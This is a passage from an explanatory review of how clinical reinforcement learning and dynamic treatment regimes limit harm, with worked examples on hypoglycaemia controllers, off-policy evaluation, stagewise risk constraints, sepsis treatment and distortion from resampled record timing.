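A limit on average time below range can still allow dangerous hypoglycemia. Over two weeks, 4% of the time is about 13 hours, which could be 54 dips of 15 minutes or one continuous episode. The measure also counts a reading of 69 mg/dL the same as a reading of 30 mg/dL. A risk score gives lower readings more weight, but its average can still hide a rare severe event.

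Rare events are also easy to miss in testing. Fox and colleagues found 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day runs of the agents they had adapted to new patients. In a subset of these runs covering more than 12 years of simulated time, they found none. If failures were independent, a subset of that size would contain none about 37% of the time.

Averages over patients also hide differences between them. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (2023) reports an average time in range of 79.0% for nine virtual patients, but individual averages ranged from 67.9% to 91.1%. Training on each patient to address these differences brings back the risk of harm during learning. When Fox and colleagues transferred agents to new virtual patients, none of the test runs failed catastrophically before further training. After about 100 days of data from the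 new patient, 0.5% did, and the final rate was 0.22%. They suggest that the agents may have learned to dose too aggressively.

Meals are another source of risk, because an agent that doesn't know about a meal can respond only once glucose starts to rise. Fox and colleagues found that announcing meals added more than four percentage points to the learned controller's time in range. Kwon and colleagues give their agents the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which makes meals easier to handle. They warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the predictions their safeguard relies on.

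The simulators used by Fox, Kwon and Zhang and their colleagues all belong to the UVA/Padova family of models. The FDA has accepted a simulator from this family as a substitute for animal trials, but an error in a shared model can affect every study that uses it. Fox and colleagues note that their simulator may miss differences between patients and changes in one patient over time. People commonly eat to correct low glucose, but Fox's virtual patients never do, which makes the agents look more dangerous than they would be. Kwon's virtual patients follow every recommendation that passes the safety checks, which makes the task easier. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, moving to a new virtual patient within the same simulator typically lowered time in range by about ten percentage points. Moving from a simulator to a person could reduce it further, but none of these studies measured that loss.

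## Treatment recommendations learned from patient records

Doctors can't let an agent try out treatments on people with sepsis or type 2 diabetes just to learn which ones do harm. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider the risk unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore mostly use *offline learning*, in which an agent learns a policy only from records of past decisions. Training this way harms no patients, but it doesn't show how the policy performs in use. Of 50 medical studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records, three tested their policies prospectively in people, and two tested theirs in a simulator.

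Statisticians call this kind of policy a *dynamic treatment regime*. In *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Wang and Tom (2026) describe the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if everyone in the population followed it.

### Estimating harm from other people's decisions

Patient records contain outcomes only for the treatments doctors chose. To estimate the harm a new policy would do, researchers look at patients whose doctors chose what the policy recommends and give each a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that a similar patient would get that treatment. Estimating one policy's results from decisions made under another is called *off-policy evaluation*.

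Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them frail. A drug causes a toxic reaction in 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others, so doctors mostly avoid giving it to the frail. A new policy would give it to everyone.

| Patients | Number | Received the drug | Toxic reactions | Weight, 1/p | Weighted reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Others | 500 | 450 | 45 | 1.11 | 50 |

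The weighted reactions add up to 250 in 1,000 patients, which is the correct 25%. But if doctors judged frailty by eye and never recorded it, the analyst sees only 65 reactions among 500 treated patients, or 13%. The policy would then appear to meet a 15% limit, although its true rate is 25%. More records from the same doctors would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. A composite objective would use the same wrong estimate.

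The calculation therefore requires *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok note in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) that observational data cannot confirm this assumption.

It also requires *positivity*, meaning that every kind of patient must have had some chance of getting each treatment. If only 5 frail patients had received the drug, each would have a weight of 100, and one more or one fewer reaction among them would change the hospital-wide estimate by 10 percentage points. The further a policy departs from what doctors already do, the fewer patients there are to check it on.

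### A limit at each stage of treatment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, object to composite outcomes because the choice of utility is often subjective and does not strictly control risk. They limit the risk at each stage instead. With T stages and two treatments to choose from at each, they

maximise E[Y_1 + … + Y_T] subject to E[R_t] ≤ τ_t for every stage t

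where Y_t is the benefit in stage t, R_t is the harm and τ_t is the threshold.

No policy can meet a risk threshold lower than the risk of giving each patient the safer treatment. A threshold higher than the risk of giving each patient the more beneficial treatment, regardless of harm, has no effect on the recommendations.

Suppose a gentle treatment harms 10% of patients, and an aggressive one has both more benefit and more risk. The patients fall into three groups of equal size.

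| Group | Added benefit | Added risk | Added benefit per unit of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The risk ranges from 0.10 if everyone gets the gentle treatment to about 0.217 if everyone gets the aggressive one. With a threshold of 0.15, the best policy gives the aggressive treatment to groups 1 and 2. Any fixed weight between 0.5 and 2 would lead to the same policy.

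The general solution works the same way. Where the two treatments conflict, patients receive the aggressive one if their added benefit per unit of added risk is above a cutoff equal to the Lagrange multiplier. Liu and colleagues assume that this ratio varies continuously across patients, so almost no patient has a ratio exactly at the cutoff. This variation removes the ties that forced earlier policies to randomise.

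The method solves a problem with several stages by working backwards. It first finds the best rule for the last stage under that stage's own limit. It then adds the benefit this rule would bring to the benefit of the stage before, finds the best rule for that stage under its limit, and repeats this back to the first stage.

This works only if the harm in each stage depends on the latest treatment and not on earlier ones, an assumption Liu and colleagues call *acute risk*. They acknowledge that it fails when harm builds up, as when the risk is the total number of highly toxic treatments a patient has had.

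It also fails in one of their own simulations. If we code each treatment as +1 or −1, the average risk in the second stage is

1 + a_2·(2·a_1 + 2)

in arbitrary units, where a_1 and a_2 are the first and second treatments. Patients who got −1 first have a risk of 1 whatever happens next. Those who got +1 first have a risk of 5 if they get +1 again and −3 if they don't. In the simulated records, a coin toss decides the first treatment. A second-stage rule can therefore meet a limit of 1.4 by giving +1 to 60% of the patients who got +1 before. But if the first-stage rule gives +1 to everybody, the same second-stage rule produces a risk of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

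The published results don't show the problem, because the second-stage figures match those for patients whose first treatment was random. The paper reports a second-stage risk of about 3.0 for a comparison method without limits. If patients followed both of that method's rules, nearly all would get +1 twice, and their risk would be about 5.

Sampling error can also push a learned rule over the limit. In the other simulation, with 400 patients and a limit of 1.4 at both stages, the learned rules had median risks of 1.40 and 1.41 in new patients. About half of the 600 rules were therefore over the limit, typically by a few per cent. A designer who wants most rules to comply has to set the limit below the real threshold. According to the paper's theory, the error in the risk shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so halving it takes at least four times as many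 patients.

### The limits applied to type 2 diabetes

Liu and colleagues tested their method on DURABLE, a trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. The trial assigned treatments at random, so doctors' unrecorded judgements could not distort the comparison, as they can in ordinary patient records.

Patients spent 24 weeks on either a daily dose of long-acting insulin (glargine) or a more intensive insulin mixture twice a day. The goal was to bring HbA1c, which measures average blood glucose over recent months, below 7%. The trial then randomly assigned a further treatment to patients who had missed this target. The others stayed on their first treatment, so the data contain no alternative to compare it with. The analysis assumes that the first treatment was the best one for these patients. It measures benefit by the fall in HbA1c and risk by the frequency of hypoglycaemia.

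The analysis covers 1,360 patients, of whom 579 entered the second stage. Liu and colleagues split the patients into training and test halves 100 times. The table gives median results on the test halves, with risks measured in hypoglycaemic events per four weeks.

| Stage 1 limit | Stage 2 limit | Fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | Stage 1 risk | Stage 2 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
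| 1.005 | None | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.547 | 0.929 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Without limits on risk, every patient starts on the mixture and moves to a stronger regimen, taken three times a day, if the mixture fails. A first-stage limit of 1.005 cuts the share who start on the mixture to 50.7%. First-stage risk falls by 11%, but HbA1c improves by 0.09 percentage points less.

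The second-stage limit works less well. In theory, the method divides patients by benefit and risk, but here it switches all of them to basal-bolus therapy, which combines long-acting insulin with doses at meals. This leaves the risk well below the threshold, so some patients could have had the stronger regimen without breaking the limit.

Liu and colleagues also took logarithms of the event counts, because a few were extremely large. A limit on the average logarithm gives less weight to extreme counts than a limit on the average count would. For example, two patients with 1 and 100 events have the same average logarithm as two patients with 10 each, although the first pair has about five times as many events.

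### Who bears an average limit

Under the first-stage limit of 1.005, 62.7% of patients with a starting HbA1c between 7% and 8% get the mixture, but only 46.3% of those between 9% and 10% do. Liu and colleagues find this sensible because intensive treatment causes more hypoglycaemia in patients in worse health. However, the patients with the highest glucose are then the least likely to get the treatment that lowers it most.

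In the three-group example, the average risk of 0.15 hides a risk of 0.20 in group 2, which group 3 offsets by forgoing the aggressive treatment. Applying the threshold to each group separately would move group 2 to the gentle treatment, and the average added benefit would fall from 0.167 to 0.10. (A fixed weight of 1 gives group 2 the same risk as the average limit does, so it offers no more protection.)

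The same policy can also exceed the limit when the mix of patients changes, even if every estimate from the original records was correct. At another hospital with only patients from groups 1 and 2, in equal numbers, its average risk is 0.175. A designer who solved the problem again for that hospital would have to withdraw the aggressive treatment from half of group 2, though nothing about those patients had changed. With a fixed weight, a patient's treatment would not depend on who else the hospital treats.

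### A weight inferred from clinicians' choices

Luckett and colleagues look for a weight in the records themselves. Their motivating case is bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants may relieve depression but also set off mania. They assume that each patient has a utility

ω·Y + (1 − ω)·Z

where Y and Z are two outcomes, both better when higher, and ω is between 0 and 1. If Z is harm with a minus sign, ω = 0.25 corresponds to a weight on harm of 0.75/0.25 = 3. They also assume that clinicians try to maximise this utility and succeed with some probability. The estimate then takes four steps:

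1. Predict both outcomes of each treatment for each patient.
2. For one candidate value of ω, work out each patient's best treatment.
3. Measure how well the clinicians' actual choices fit, allowing for mistakes.
4. Repeat for other values of ω and keep the one that fits best.

Suppose clinicians usually give the aggressive treatment to groups 1 and 2 and seldom to group 3. Any weight on harm between 0.5 and 2 fits these choices equally well. But clinicians obeying a hospital limit of 0.15 on average risk would make the same choices, whatever their patients wanted. The weight the method infers would then reflect the hospital's rule rather than the patients' preferences.

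Errors of judgement also distort the estimated weight on harm. Clinicians who think the added risk is twice what it is will act as if harm mattered twice as much, and the estimate will double. In the extreme case where one treatment is always more effective and always riskier, and clinicians choose it 80% of the time, they may care only about effectiveness and be right 80% of the time, or care only about safety and be wrong 80% of the time. Both explanations have the same likelihood in the model, so the analyst has to assume that clinicians are right more often than not.

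Luckett and colleagues' simulations can't test these assumptions because the simulated clinicians follow the model exactly, but the simulations do show how much data the method needs. The table gives the average utility when preferences vary from patient to patient.

| Patients in the records | Best possible policy | Policy with inferred preferences | Policy that considers only Y | Simulated clinicians |
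|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.59 | 0.50 |

With 100 patients, inferring preferences does worse than ignoring the second outcome. The large gain over the clinicians comes mostly from the simulation's design, which has them choose the wrong treatment nearly 40% of the time. A test for whether patients' preferences differ detected real differences in only 53% to 68% of simulations, even with 500 patients.

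### Patients who want different things

For patients in group 2, the aggressive treatment adds 0.20 benefit and 0.10 risk. A patient who weighs harm at 1 gains 0.10 on balance, while one who weighs it at 3 loses 0.10. As in dose-finding trials, a single weight or limit for everybody must be wrong for one of them. Luckett and colleagues let the weight ω vary with recorded characteristics, but two patients with identical records still get the same weight.

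Asking patients about their preferences solves this only when risk is part of a composite objective and a good questionnaire exists, which Luckett and colleagues say is often not the case. When risk is a constraint, following patients' answers can make the problem infeasible. If everyone in group 3 is willing to accept the extra risk and the hospital respects their wishes, the average risk rises to 0.217, which exceeds the limit of 0.15.

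Another option is a *set-valued* regime, which Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson proposed in 2014 for cases where outcomes conflict. It returns a set of acceptable treatments, and the patient and doctor choose from it. In the simplest version, a treatment is excluded only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. All three doses from the first section would stay in the set, including the medium dose, which no fixed weight can select. But a set that contains every treatment gives them little guidance. With several stages, the value of an early treatment also depends on what the patient will choose later, so the designer has to predict those choices.

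In *Optimal individualized treatment regimes for survival data with competing risks*, Zhou, Freeman and colleagues (2024) study severe artery disease in the legs, which can lead to limb loss or death. For each patient, they keep every treatment whose expected survival time is within a chosen tolerance of the longest, then pick the one with the lowest risk of the event that matters most, such as limb loss. Suppose three treatments give 40, 39 and 35 months of survival, with limb-loss risks of 30%, 20% and 10%. A tolerance of 5% keeps the first two treatments and selects the second, while a tolerance of 15% keeps all three and selects the third.

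A policy that only minimised limb loss could favour treatments that kill people sooner, because patients who die can no longer lose a limb. Putting survival first avoids this problem. Someone still has to set the tolerance for lost survival time, and patients may disagree about whether to give up five months of life for a 20-point reduction in the risk of losing a leg.

### What a survival reward leaves out in sepsis

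Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. A natural reward for a sepsis treatment policy is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Fatal side effects already lower this reward, so they don't need to be counted separately. But the reward omits harm that patients survive. A policy that saves 80% of patients and leaves half of the survivors on dialysis scores the same as one that saves 80% with their kidneys intact. The reward also arrives only once, after many decisions, so it gives little indication of which ones helped.

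Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, base the reward on the SOFA score instead, which rates how badly the patient's organs are failing. They keep lactate, a sign that tissues are short of blood, out of the reward and limit it to 8.5 mmol/L. Their constraint covers the time between a doctor's visits as well as the visits themselves:

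P(the patient stays in the safe range at every moment) ≥ 1 − α

The agent chooses both the treatment and the time of the next assessment, with at most K assessments. At each assessment, the current lactate plus the largest plausible rise before the next one must stay within the limit. If lactate can rise by at most 0.5 an hour, a patient at 6.5 can wait four hours and a patient at 8.0 only one. The proof allows for two failures in each interval, an unusually large disturbance and a failed safety check, so each may have a probability of at most α/(2K). With α = 5% and K = 8, that is about 0.3%.

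In simulation with K = 8, they compared CPO with SAC, a standard training method that has no constraint.

| Training | Assessment times | Runs that stayed safe | Average SOFA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Chosen by the agent | 100% | 7.85 |
| CPO | Evenly spaced | 0.6% | 8.15 |
| SAC | Chosen by the agent | 25.8% | 8.92 |
| SAC | Evenly spaced | 0% | 8.25 |

The constraint barely helped when assessments were evenly spaced, and flexible timing was not enough without the constraint. Together they kept every run safe and gave the lowest SOFA score, so here the limit did not make the patient worse off. Wang and colleagues suggest that limiting lactate kept the agent away from treatments that look good briefly and then destabilise the patient.

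However, "safe" means less here than it seems to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and associate levels above 4 with significantly higher mortality. Under the agent with a perfect safety record, average lactate was 6.2. The safety figures also cover only the period from 20 hours onwards, although the constraint is meant to apply at every moment. The experiments used a constant margin instead of the one from the proof. The main simulator models a single patient, and the agent could practise in it freely, so the results don't show that a policy learned only from records would be safe.

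### When the timing in the records is wrong

Doctors act at irregular times, but most learning algorithms require a decision at every step. Researchers therefore often average records into fixed windows, commonly four hours long for sepsis. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data with altered timing.

Averaging readings over a time window can hide harm. Glucose readings of 50 and 150 average to 100, which looks safe, so a cost for hypoglycaemia would miss the low reading. Time windows can also make cause and effect appear reversed. To avoid using information from after a decision, researchers usually pair the decisions in one window with readings from the window before. Suppose the windows run from 8:00 to 12:00 and from 12:00 to 16:00. A patient's glucose jumps at 13:00, and a nurse responds by raising the insulin at 13:14. The record then shows more insulin after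 a normal morning, followed by high glucose, as if the insulin had caused the rise. Frost and colleagues studied the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin and found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where staff had responded to a high or low reading.

They then measured the damage in a simulated trial on virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained agent played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician, whose decisions came 10 minutes to two hours apart. Three offline algorithms learned from this clinician's records, either with the original timing or after resampling, and treated new virtual patients. (Frost and colleagues attribute their reward to Magni, but its constants are those of Kovatchev's score, which is more lenient towards low glucose.)

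With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the records clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timing. Off-policy evaluation on the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for agents that at best matched the clinician, because the policy and its evaluation relied on the same distorted history. On records with the original timing, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

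The intervals in this trial were random, whereas in a hospital they depend on how the patient is doing. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* warns that this can create a false link between treatment and outcome. If doctors see patients more often when they are doing badly, for example, bad outcomes will be overrepresented in the records. The paper corrects for this with a second weight, based on how likely a visit was, and applies the method to a choice between two antidepressants in British health records. Both weights work only if the records include whatever prompted the treatment and the visit.
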